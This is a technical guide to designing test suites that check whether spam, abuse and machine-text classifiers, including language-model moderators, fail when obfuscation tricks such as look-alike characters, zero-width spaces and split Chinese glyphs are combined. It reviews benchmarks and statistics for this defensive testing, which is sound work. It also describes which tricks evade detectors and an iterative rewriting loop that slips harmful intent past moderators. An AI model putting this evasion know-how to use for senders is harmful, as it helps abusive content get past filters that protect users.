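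The researchers looked through the altered texts and chose rates that kept the changes inconspicuous, but they didn't test whether readers could still understand the texts. Some alterations change the meaning. In a published example, a film review gives praise for "bringing back" an actor, and synonym replacement changes the phrase to "taking down". This matters less for detectors of machine writing, because a machine-written text is still machine-written when its meaning changes, but a spam or abuse filter might be right to change its label.

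RAID's public leaderboard separates detectors that trained on its data from those that didn't. The organisers score detectors on a tenth of the dataset, whose labels they withhold. Researchers still use these texts, as Mady and colleagues did in 2026. Each text has at most one alteration, so a high average score doesn't show that a detector can handle several at once.

### SinoGlyphBench varies where the changes fall

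Chinese characters often consist of smaller parts that are characters themselves. The character 加 ("add") combines 力 ("strength") and 口 ("mouth"). One of SinoGlyphBench's two techniques writes the parts side by side, as 力口. The other replaces them with similar shapes from another script, such as the Japanese letters カロ.

For each text, Wang and colleagues marked the words that determine the correct label, such as an insult. They then made three altered versions with each technique: one that changes only those words, one that changes only the rest, and one that changes both. The benchmark has 980 texts, and 157 of them form a stricter set in which the two parts offer equally many characters to change. Twelve language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled the plain and altered versions, which produced 176,916 paired results:

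| Part of the text altered | Drop in accuracy | Correct decisions that stayed correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding words | 4.4 points | 77.3% |
| Everything else | 2.1 points | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 points | 68.3% |
| Average | 5.0 points | 75.7% |

On average, the alterations raised the share of harmful texts that the models missed by 6.1 points and the share of harmless or unclear texts that they flagged by 4.7 points. Because both kinds of error increased, an operator can't offset them just by moving a threshold. A suite with only harmful texts would not have measured the increase in flagged harmless or unclear texts.

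The location of a change matters even when the amount of change is about the same. In SinoGlyphBench, accuracy fell by 2.0 points more when the deciding words were changed than when the other words were, and by 1.8 points more after adjusting for the share of characters changed. SinoGlyphBench doesn't test strength independently, because the choice of location determines that share.

The benchmark's closest test of a combination changes both parts, although this combines two places rather than two techniques. Changing both lowered accuracy by 2 points more than the sum of the separate drops. On the other measure, however, 68.3 per cent of correct decisions survived, more than the expected figure of about 63 per cent if the two effects were independent (0.773 × 0.816). Because the two measures disagree, the benchmark gives no clear sign that changes in the two places make each other worse.

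SinoGlyphBench never applies both glyph techniques to the same text. Some of its source texts already contain disguises, such as words replaced by others that sound alike, so some of the altered texts do combine techniques. But the "plain" versions of those texts contain the same disguises, and the results don't separate these texts from the rest.

Results varied widely between models. On the stricter set in text form, which includes both split characters and shapes from other scripts, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 92 per cent of its correct decisions and Intern-S1-Pro kept 43 per cent. Giving the models a picture instead of text raised the share of correct decisions they kept from 76 to 81 per cent for shapes from other scripts, but lowered it from 84 to 78 per cent for split characters. 力 and カ look almost identical in a picture, but the model still has to recombine 力口 into one character. The picture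 results cover only the ten models that accept images. Adding a warning about obfuscation to the prompt raised the figures by only 1 to 1.5 points.

The alterations may not have caused all of the lost decisions, since language models can give different answers to the same request. Wang and colleagues limited this variation by using the most predictable setting where a model had one. The variation affects the drop in accuracy less, because random changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right partly cancel out.

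The labels are also uncertain. Two annotators labelled all 980 texts, and their agreement was 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team later reviewed and reconciled the differences. The models gave the reference label to only about half of the plain texts, a figure calculated from the published results for each label. Comparing each altered text with its own plain version makes the results usable despite this.

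To check that the characters remained legible, two people tried to identify the original character behind each of 572 altered forms, and they succeeded 99.13 per cent of the time. They saw each form without context, which is a hard test of a single character but doesn't measure how easily people read whole sentences of altered characters.

### EvoHarmBench counts only readable evasions

If a tester combines enough visible changes, any filter will eventually miss the text because nobody could read it. EvoHarmBench excludes such cases from its main measure, which it calls ASR@Readable:

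ASR@Readable = rewrites that pass the moderator and still convey the harmful intent / all rewrites

A language model scores how recognisable the intent remains, from 0 to 1, and a rewrite counts only if it scores at least 0.5. If 60 of 100 rewrites pass the moderator and 45 of those score at least 0.5, the result is 45 per cent instead of 60.

Across seven leading language models, the average reached 80.3 per cent after twelve rounds in which another model revised its rewriting strategy in response to the moderator's decisions. The rewrites could also use metaphor, slang and words that sound alike, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of character changes alone. It also depends on the programs that rewrite and compare the texts. When Jian and colleagues had people judge a sample of rewrites that had passed the moderator, the judges agreed with the scoring model on 83.8 per cent of those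 it had counted as recognisable. Jian and colleagues consider the measure conservative because in most disagreements the model had underestimated how harmful a text remained.

This kind of score matters most for combinations of visible changes, because hidden characters leave the word legible. EvoHarmBench contains no harmless texts, as Jian and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't measure false positives.

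### Tools that can chain alterations

TextAttack, a programming framework from 2020, lets a tester build an attack from a goal, a set of constraints, a search method, and either one kind of change or a pool of several. TextFlint, a robustness-testing platform from 2021, also supports combinations of its alterations. HateCheck, from the same year, is a fixed collection of short test sentences for hate-speech classifiers. It has separate tests for several kinds of altered spelling, such as digits in place of letters and missing letters.

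A test suite that can chain alterations can detect combined evasion only if the tester also runs each technique alone, within the same edit budget, and keeps the results separate.

For DetectRL, Wu and colleagues used TextAttack to run three published attacks, which alter characters, words or both. Shill and Nandi found that the texts with look-alike characters also contain replaced words, so DetectRL does include combinations. But Wu and colleagues report the three attacks together as "perturbation", so readers cannot isolate the effect of the look-alikes from that figure. Another category, "data mixing", consists of texts that join sentences from different writers or models, not texts that combine obfuscation techniques.

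Altering the machine-written texts reduced the average AUC of detectors without task-specific training from 0.78 to 0.39. An AUC below 0.5 means that these detectors tended to rate altered machine text as more human than text people had written. When Wu and colleagues altered the human texts instead, the average rose to 0.88, so the changes made text look more human to the detectors regardless of who wrote it.

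Performance barely dropped for classifiers trained on the perturbations, which had an average AUC of 0.97. A RoBERTa classifier trained only on unaltered machine text scored 64 on altered text, on a scale where 100 means no missed texts and no false alarms. The same kind of classifier scored 99 after training on altered text. The higher score shows that the classifier can handle familiar changes, but it gives little information about new ones.

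### What a pass on single techniques means

RAID's eleven techniques can occur alone or together in 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 ways, and the benchmark covers 11 of them. Testing all 55 pairs on every text would add almost 29 million texts to a dataset of 6.3 million. This increase in size is a good reason to leave out most combinations, but it doesn't justify leaving out the pair of look-alikes and zero-width spaces, which would make RAID only about 8 per cent larger.

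Passing a test of one technique is evidence that a classifier withstands that technique at the strength, positions and threshold tested. Whether it would also withstand combinations depends on why it passed. GPTZero had the same recall, 66.2 per cent, for look-alikes, zero-width spaces, extra spaces and extra paragraph breaks, which suggests that the service restores all four kinds of text to nearly the same form before scoring them. If it deletes invisible characters and then replaces look-alikes one character at a time, it would also undo a combination of look-alikes and zero-width spaces. Dugan and colleagues don't report how the service works, so this is a guess, which a test of the two together could confirm.

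A pass is less reassuring if the classifier passed narrowly or flagged the text because of the odd characters themselves. The smaller GPT-2 detector labelled nearly every machine-written text with look-alike characters as human, and nearly every one with zero-width spaces as machine-written. Neither result helps predict how it would label a text containing both.

A failure on one technique is easier to interpret, because worst-case recall against combinations can't be any higher.

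Dugan and colleagues expect developers to specialise in whatever a public benchmark tests, even if they don't train on its examples. Developers who do train on RAID show their classifier each technique, but never two in the same text. Mason and colleagues used the same approach to train the image models that struggled with pairs.

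## What should a test suite include to catch combined tricks?

To find combined evasion, a tester has to compare the classifier's decisions on each message in plain form, with each technique alone, and with techniques combined. The rest of the suite rules out other explanations for a missed message, such as extra edits, a shifted threshold, or text that people can't read.

In this table, "reasoned" marks a recommendation that follows from the mechanisms explained earlier. It doesn't mean that published support is lacking.

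| Part of the suite | What goes wrong without it | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain messages | The tester blames an alteration for a message the classifier always missed | Wang and colleagues on Chinese posts |
| Each technique alone | A combination looks stronger than its parts when one part did all the damage | Dugan and colleagues |
| Every pair | Combined evasion stays hidden | Rowe and colleagues on images; reasoned for text |
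| Both orders | Faults that depend on the order stay hidden | Hsiung and colleagues on images; reasoned for text |
| Several strengths | The only strength tested may be too weak or too strong to reveal anything | Creanga and Dinu |
| Equal edit budgets | Extra edits look like an interaction | Tramèr and Boneh on images; reasoned for text |
| Selected triples | A classifier that withstands pairs may fail against three techniques | Mason and colleagues on images; reasoned for text |
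| Combinations kept out of training | Familiarity looks like resistance | Salman and colleagues for single techniques; reasoned for pairs |
| Cleaning on and off | The tester credits the classifier with the cleaner's work | Shill and Nandi |
| Altered harmless text | A classifier that flags every odd character looks resistant | Shill and Nandi |
| Legitimate multilingual text | The classifier blocks ordinary writing unnoticed | reasoned |
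| Human readability check | Unreadable text counts as evasion | Jian and colleagues |
| Adaptive search | Random edits miss the most damaging ones | Zhang and colleagues |

### Choosing the messages

A workable test suite has 1,000 messages that the classifier should flag and 1,000 harmless ones, all from the kind of traffic it will handle. Each altered text keeps a link to its original. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang et al.) compares an altered text only with an original tested using the same model, prompt and input format, so the alteration is the only planned difference.

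The labels need checking first. Shill and Nandi found that 336 of the 1,008 records labeled "human" in one of DetectRL's prepared evaluation sets contained machine-written text. They found the errors by matching the records to the source collection and comparing short runs of characters. An error of that size would obscure most interactions between tricks.

A test suite should report results for short and long messages separately. When Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words, RADAR's recall rose from 24 to 74 per cent, but at the same threshold it also flagged 61 per cent of human texts of that length.

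Spam often arrives in near-identical copies, and a tester learns little more from a thousand copies of one template than from one. The tester should therefore take only a few messages from each campaign.

The suite should alter harmless messages in the same ways as the others. It should also include ordinary, unaltered messages that contain unusual characters, such as Persian with non-joiners, Thai with zero-width spaces, Russian with English brand names, Vietnamese, and emoji that depend on joiners. The false positive rate should be measured separately for each language. If the classifier flags none of 300 Persian messages, its true rate for such messages is probably below 1 per cent, since a rate of 1 per cent would produce at least one flag in about 95 of 100 samples of that size.

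### Counting the cells

A cell is one choice of techniques and strengths, applied to every message. Take eight techniques: look-alikes, invisible characters, direction controls, combining marks, full-width letters, digits for letters, spaces between letters, and misspellings. They give these counts:

pairs = (8 × 7) / 2 = 28

ordered pairs = 8 × 7 = 56

triples = (8 × 7 × 6) / 6 = 56

With three strengths per technique, such as 2, 4 and 6 edits, each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 settings, so the 28 pairs have 252 in total.

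The pairs then contain 4 to 12 edits in total, so for comparison the tester needs to run each technique alone at 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 edits. For a pair with 4 + 4 edits, the results for each technique alone at 4 edits give the prediction, and the difference between the pair's actual result and that prediction is the interaction. The results for each technique alone at 8 edits show whether mixing does more damage than the same number of edits of one kind.

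Direction controls don't fit this budget well. To store "teapot" backwards, you have to add an override, usually add a second control to end it, and rearrange six letters. For pairs that include direction controls, the tester can also match the number of altered words and report both measures.

A program can find which pairs of techniques need testing in both orders by applying them to the same target letters in each order and comparing the resulting strings. If the strings are identical, one order is enough. They will differ if a digit substitution and a look-alike substitution both target the "a" in "teapot", because the one that runs first changes the letter and leaves the other without a target. Testing the reverse order at the middle strength adds at most 28 cells.

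The suite should also vary where the edits fall. In half the messages of each pair cell, both techniques should alter the same word, and in the other half they should alter different words. Without the same-word half, the suite would miss faults like the one in the "invoice" cleaner. Some edits should fall in the words that determine the label, since Wang and colleagues found that changing those words did more damage.

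Testing all 56 triples is rarely worthwhile. The tester can pick about ten, starting with those that contain a pair with a large interaction and those that involve several steps of the cleaner. If there is no further effect of having three techniques together, the expected recall for techniques A, B and C is:

R(ABC) = R(AB) × R(AC) × R(BC) × R(plain) / (R(A) × R(B) × R(C))

For example, if a classifier scores 95 per cent on plain text, 92 per cent against each single technique and 85 per cent against each pair, the predicted score against all three together is about 75 per cent. A much lower result would mean that combining all three has an effect that no pair has.

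The whole design has this size:

| Part | Cells |
| --- | --- |
| Plain messages | 1 |
| Eight single techniques at six strengths | 48 |
| 28 pairs at nine settings | 252 |
| Reverse orders at the middle strength | up to 28 |
| Selected triples with four edits of each kind | 10 |
| Total | up to 339 |

With 2,000 messages per cell, that is up to 678,000 texts, or 1,356,000 if each is tested with cleaning on and again with it off. A classifier that handles 100 texts a second would get through the larger number in just under four hours. A language model that takes 3.9 seconds per decision would need 61 days if it handled one request at a time, so it would need parallel requests or a smaller suite.

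### Cleaning on and off

Running the suite with cleaning off measures the classifier's own resistance, and running it with cleaning on measures the system people will use. Both runs are necessary because an update to the cleaner can expose a weakness in the classifier that the cleaner had been masking.

The tester should also be able to switch off each cleaning step separately. Shill and Nandi found that their cleaner restored from 0 to 92 per cent of normal detection on texts with extra spaces, depending on the detector. Adding a step that reduces each run of spaces to a single space raised the range to 90–100 per cent, but it also increased false positives on plain human text for one of the nine detectors. A tester who ran only the complete cleaner couldn't have traced that increase to the new step.

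Many cleaned texts don't need scoring. If an altered message and its plain version are identical after cleaning, a deterministic classifier will give them the same score. The comparison has to use the cleaned plain message, because cleaning changes some plain text too. Shill and Nandi's cleaner restored 97 per cent of the zero-width texts exactly, so this shortcut would have avoided nearly all the scoring for that technique.

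### What covering arrays can and can't do

The 339 cells are a small part of the 4⁸ = 65,536 possible settings for eight techniques with four levels each (off and three strengths). Software testers have the same problem with configuration options, and one of their solutions is the covering array, a table in which each row is a test and each column is a factor. In an array of strength t, every combination of values in any t columns appears in at least one row.

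The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, gives a five-row array of strength 2 for four on/off factors. With obfuscation techniques as the factors, it looks like this:

| Test | Look-alikes | Digits | Spaces | Invisible characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on | on |
| 4 | on | on | off | on |
| 5 | on | on | on | off |

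Any two columns contain all four combinations of off and on, and the array needs 5 tests instead of 16. NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing* has an array of 13 tests that covers every combination of settings for any three of ten on/off options, which have 1,024 possible combinations. For n factors with v values each, the number of tests needed to cover every combination of t factors is proportional to vᵗ log n, so adding strength levels increases the number of tests much more than adding techniques does. For eight techniques with four levels each, 24 tests are enough to cover every pair.

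The case for covering arrays rests on what NIST calls the interaction rule, the empirical finding that one or two factors cause most software failures and larger groups cause progressively fewer. In a NASA database application, 67 per cent of the failures were each triggered by a single value. Tests of all pairs would have found 93 per cent, and tests of all triples 98 per cent. NIST warns that testing only pairs may miss 10 to 40 per cent of bugs, or more. Its researchers have never seen a failure that required more than six factors, according to NIST's *Combinatorial testing*. These findings are about faults in conventional programs, so applying them to trained classifiers would be a guess.

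A more basic problem with covering arrays in this setting is that they can cover every pair of techniques without testing any pair by itself. No test in the array above uses exactly two techniques. In the array for eight techniques with four levels, a typical test would use about six at once. Many of those texts would be unreadable, and their edit budgets would vary. The tester also couldn't calculate the interaction between two techniques without a result for that pair by itself.

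One technique can also hide the effect of others. Suppose look-alikes and digits together defeat a classifier. The classifier should miss tests 4 and 5, and the tester can identify the pair because it is the only one in both. But if the classifier also flags every text with an invisible character, it catches test 4 and misses only test 5. The cause could then be any of the three pairs in test 5, or all three techniques together.

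An ordinary array doesn't vary the order or position of the edits either, unless the tester adds columns for them.

Covering arrays suit the cleaner much better than the classifier. NIST points out that a large set of tests is of little use unless the tester knows the correct result of each one. For a cleaner that should repair every technique in the array, the correct result is always the cleaned plain message, however many techniques are present and whether or not people can read the altered text. The tester can also check automatically that cleaning a message twice gives the same result as cleaning it once. NIST describes a similar approach with smart cards, where automatic checks inside the code found 80 to 90 per cent of the errors.

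The 13-test array can cover ten on/off factors. Eight can be techniques, and the other two can set whether the edits fall in the same word and which of two orders they are applied in. Because the array includes every combination of settings for any three factors, at least one test puts look-alikes and invisible characters in the same word, which is the condition for the "invoice" fault. Each test still needs several random placements, because the fault doesn't appear at one of the six positions in "invoice".

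NIST's *Covering Array Library* (2016) provides ready-made arrays for factors that all have the same number of values. Some combinations are impossible. For example, a digit and a Cyrillic letter can't both replace the same "a". Deleting a test that contains an impossible combination also removes the other pairs in that test. NIST therefore recommends giving the impossible combinations to the program that generates the array, which can then cover the remaining pairs in other tests.

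A developer with an existing suite may prefer to measure what it covers and add what is missing. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues note in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications* that covering arrays aren't practical in some testing situations. Counting every on/off combination of techniques, however, can overstate how well a suite covers combined tricks. RAID's eleven techniques form 55 pairs, each with four on/off combinations, or 220 in all. RAID covers three of the four for every pair, since it has texts with neither technique and with each one alone. Its coverage is therefore 75 per cent, although no text contains two techniques. A test for combined tricks should count only the combinations with both techniques on, and RAID has none of them.

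### Combinations kept out of training

If a developer trains a classifier on all 28 pairs, good results on those pairs don't show how it will handle a new one. Some pairs should therefore appear only in the tests. Each technique in those pairs should still appear in training, because otherwise the tests would measure how the classifier handles an unfamiliar technique, not just an unfamiliar combination.

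The 28 pairs can be split into seven groups of four so that each group contains every technique once, just as a round-robin tournament schedules eight teams over seven rounds. One group could be look-alikes with invisible characters, direction controls with combining marks, full-width letters with digits, and spaces with misspellings. If that group is held out for testing, training on the other 24 pairs still covers each technique in six combinations.

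The developer then compares that classifier with a second copy trained on all 28 pairs and the same number of altered texts. If recall on the four held-out pairs is 90 per cent for the second copy and 70 per cent for the first, having seen those pairs in training accounts for about 20 points. Repeating this for all seven groups takes seven training runs and tests every pair once as a new combination. If seven runs are too many, testing one group is still useful.

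The training data must also exclude every version of each test message, including the plain one. Otherwise, the classifier may recognise a message from its unaltered words.

### Checking that people can read the text

Three of the eight techniques (look-alikes, invisible characters and direction controls) normally leave the displayed text unchanged. The tester can check the three pairs they form by comparing images of the plain and altered messages in the fonts readers are likely to have, but the other 25 pairs need human readers.

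Readability checks can start with the strongest setting of each pair, because if people can read messages with six edits of each kind, they can probably read those with fewer. With 40 messages per pair and three readers per message, this takes 3,000 judgements. Each reader writes down the altered word and labels the message. Other readers do the same with the plain version, because people also make mistakes with unaltered text.

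Readers can understand an altered word without finding it natural. In one test by Wang and colleagues, annotators compared 200 pairs of altered Chinese text, with shapes from other scripts in one version and split characters in the other. They preferred the shapes from other scripts in 148 pairs and the split characters in 20, although readers could recover the original character almost every time with either kind. A tester who wants to know what senders would actually use needs to ask readers both whether they can understand the text and whether it looks natural.

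If people can't read a cell, the tester should report its recall separately and leave it out when choosing the worst cell.

### An adaptive search after the fixed tests

Random placement estimates the risk from a sender who doesn't know how the classifier responds. A search tries many variants of a message and uses the classifier's scores to choose the next ones, so it estimates the risk from a sender who keeps trying. The fixed tests should run before the search because their results can be compared over time. They use the same texts for every version of the classifier, while a search produces different texts for each version.

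The search can start from the cells with the largest interactions. For each message, it gets the same number of attempts with the first technique, with the second, and with both, and the same edit budget each time. The number of attempts has a large effect. If each random version has a 1 per cent chance of getting through, one attempt succeeds 1 per cent of the time, while 100 independent attempts succeed 63 per cent of the time:

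1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Results are most useful when reported at several attempt limits, such as 10, 100 and 1,000. A combination has more possible versions than either technique alone, so a short search covers a smaller share of them and may understate the danger.

If the search finds nothing, the classifier may still be vulnerable, because a search can miss many damaging edits, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' test.

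### Thresholds and rates

The tester should fix the threshold on plain text before scoring any altered text. Shill and Nandi split their plain human texts in half, set each threshold at the score that 1 per cent of one half exceeded, and measured everything on the other half. Averaged over the detectors, the thresholds flagged 1.1 per cent of the plain human texts from RAID in that second half and 0.9 per cent of those from DetectRL, close to the 1 per cent target.

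Choosing a new threshold for each alteration would hide the damage. DetectRL's original evaluation did this, so, as Shill and Nandi point out, it couldn't show a change in the false positive rate. AUC has a similar weakness because it doesn't use a threshold. When Shill and Nandi paraphrased machine-written texts, AUC for the Binoculars detector rose from 0.854 to 0.935, but recall at the fixed threshold fell from 74 to 68 per cent.

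A test suite should report recall and false positive rate for each cell. An average over all the cells can hide one where the classifier misses everything, so the suite should also report the worst result among the cells whose text people can still read.

The developer has to rerun the whole suite after changing the underlying model, even if the new model is better on plain text. Shill and Nandi ran Fast-DetectGPT with a small and a larger language model. The larger one did better on plain text but flagged 99.9 per cent of human texts containing zero-width characters, compared with 2 per cent for the smaller one.

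### Interaction on recall and on score

A second interaction, calculated from the raw scores, helps explain the interaction on recall:

score interaction = score(A) + score(B) − score(plain) − score(both)

In the earlier example of a used-up margin, the raw scores were +3 for the plain message, +1 with either technique alone and −1 with both. The score interaction is 1 + 1 − 3 + 1 = 0, even though the message gets past the classifier only when the techniques are combined. If either technique alone left the score at +2.5 and both together lowered it to −1, the interaction would be 2.5 + 2.5 − 3 + 1 = 3. Each technique would then strengthen the other's effect, as happens when each removes one of two familiar pieces of a word.

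This calculation needs raw scores. On the 0-to-1 scale, the used-up margin example gives 0.73 + 0.73 − 0.95 − 0.27 = 0.24, an interaction that comes entirely from converting raw scores to probabilities. If a classifier returns only a probability p, the tester can usually recover the raw score as ln(p / (1 − p)), unless the program has rounded p to 0 or 1.

To compare classifiers with different score ranges, the tester can divide each change in score by the gap between the average scores of plain harmful and plain harmless messages. Shill and Nandi use this unit for single alterations. Zero-width characters moved the word-probability detector's scores 2.3 gaps towards "machine" for human texts and only 1.4 for machine texts, which explains why it flagged so much human writing.

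### Why the same messages call for a paired bootstrap

Suppose that a tester uses a different set of 1,000 messages for each of four cells (plain, technique A, technique B and both) and that recall is near 90 per cent in all of them. Each recall then has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000. The interaction depends on all four about equally, so its standard error is:

√(4 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 points

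An interaction would have to exceed about 3.7 points to stand out from chance in a single test.

With the same messages in every cell, the four results aren't independent. Many messages are easy or hard in every version, and they have no effect on the interaction. These figures are invented:

| Messages | Plain | Look-alikes | Invisible characters | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 870 | flagged | flagged | flagged | flagged |
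| 70 | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| 10 | flagged | missed | flagged | missed |
| 10 | flagged | flagged | missed | missed |
| 40 | flagged | flagged | flagged | missed |
| Recall | 93% | 92% | 92% | 87% |

The predicted recall is 0.92 × 0.92 / 0.93, or 91 per cent, so the interaction is 4 points. The interaction comes entirely from the 40 messages in the last group. Its standard error is about 0.6 points, whereas the formula for independent cells gives 1.8, so the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 2.8 to 5.2 points instead of 0.5 to 7.5.

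A paired bootstrap takes this into account without a special formula:

1. Draw 1,000 harmful messages at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and keep all versions of each message together.
2. Draw the plain harmless messages in the same way and set the threshold again.
3. Recalculate recall and the interaction for every cell.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the results for a cell is its interval.

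Shill and Nandi used 1,000 repetitions and set the threshold again in each one. If several messages come from the same spam campaign, the program should draw whole campaigns instead of single messages. Otherwise, near-copies count as separate evidence and the intervals are too narrow.

### Correcting for many cells

Testing all 252 pair cells at the 5 per cent level would produce about 13 false alarms even if none had a real interaction. The simplest correction is to divide 5 per cent by 252, which lowers the level to about 0.02 per cent. An interaction then has to exceed 3.7 standard errors, instead of 2, to count as significant. That threshold is about 7 points with independent messages and 2.3 points in the paired example.

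A bootstrap with 1,000 repetitions can't directly measure a probability as small as 0.02 per cent, but it can produce one cutoff for all the cells. In each repetition, the program calculates how many standard errors each cell's interaction has moved from its original estimate, and records the largest movement. The cutoff is the value that only 5 per cent of these largest movements exceed. It is often lower than 3.7, because cells that share messages and techniques tend to move together.

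A tester who only needs a shortlist for further testing can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms on the list rather than the chance of even one false alarm.

The worst cell needs a second check because chance affects which cell scores lowest. Even if true recall were 90 per cent in all 252 cells, the lowest measured recall would typically be about 87 per cent with 1,000 independent messages per cell. The tester should rerun the ten worst cells on new messages and report the new figures.

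### A minimum version for a small team

A small team can begin with 300 harmful and 300 harmless messages and four techniques: look-alikes, invisible characters, digits for letters and spaces between letters. Every altered message gets six edits, either six of one kind or three of each kind. Each single technique appears in three random placements:

| Part | Cells |
| --- | --- |
| Plain messages | 1 |
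| Four single techniques, three placements each | 12 |
| Six pairs, with both techniques in the same word where possible | 6 |
| Total | 19 |

That comes to 11,400 texts, or 22,800 tests if each text is run with cleaning on and off. The suite also includes a few hundred ordinary messages in the languages the service handles. Two colleagues can check whether a sample of the visible combinations is readable.

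For each pair of techniques, the team can count the harmful messages that the classifier flags in plain form and with each technique alone but misses when the two are combined. Some of these misses will occur by chance because the edits fall in different places. As a control, the team counts the messages that the classifier flags in plain form and in two placements of a single technique but misses in a third. If the count for a pair is 15 and the controls range from 2 to 4, the pair deserves a closer look. If the count is 0 out of 300, failures of this kind are probably rarer than 1 per cent for random placements of that strength.

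This version will find large failures, but it can't rule out small interactions. It also doesn't cover the other techniques or a sender who searches for the best placement.

### Tracing a failure

When the classifier misses a combined message but catches the single-technique versions, two checks in this order locate the likely cause:

| Check | Result | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean the plain, single-technique and combined versions and compare the texts | Only the combined version differs | cleaning |
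| Move the same edits within the word so that they break fewer tokens | The classifier flags the message again | tokenisation |
| Neither check finds a fault | The classifier still misses the message | the model |

If the cleaned combined text is identical to the cleaned plain text, the alteration can't explain the difference, and the tester should look for random variation in the classifier's answers. For visible changes that the cleaner was not meant to repair, the tester should go straight to the tokenisation check. Moving an edit can change the score for reasons other than tokenisation, so one message is weak evidence, and the tester should repeat the check on all the messages that fail in the same cell.

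When the model is the cause, the developer can use the score interaction to decide what to try. A value near zero suggests that the combined tricks used up the margin, so the developer can lower the threshold, if the false positive rate allows it, or train for a wider margin. If the value is large, the developer can try adding combined examples to the training data, while holding back other pairs of tricks for the next test.

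When the classifier is a language model, tests can show more precisely why it failed. Wang and colleagues had their models return the characters they detected, the message they recovered, a short interpretation and a label. If the recovered message is right but the label is wrong, better cleaning is unlikely to help, and the problem is more likely to be in the policy instructions or the model's judgement. Asking for the label in a separate request is safer.
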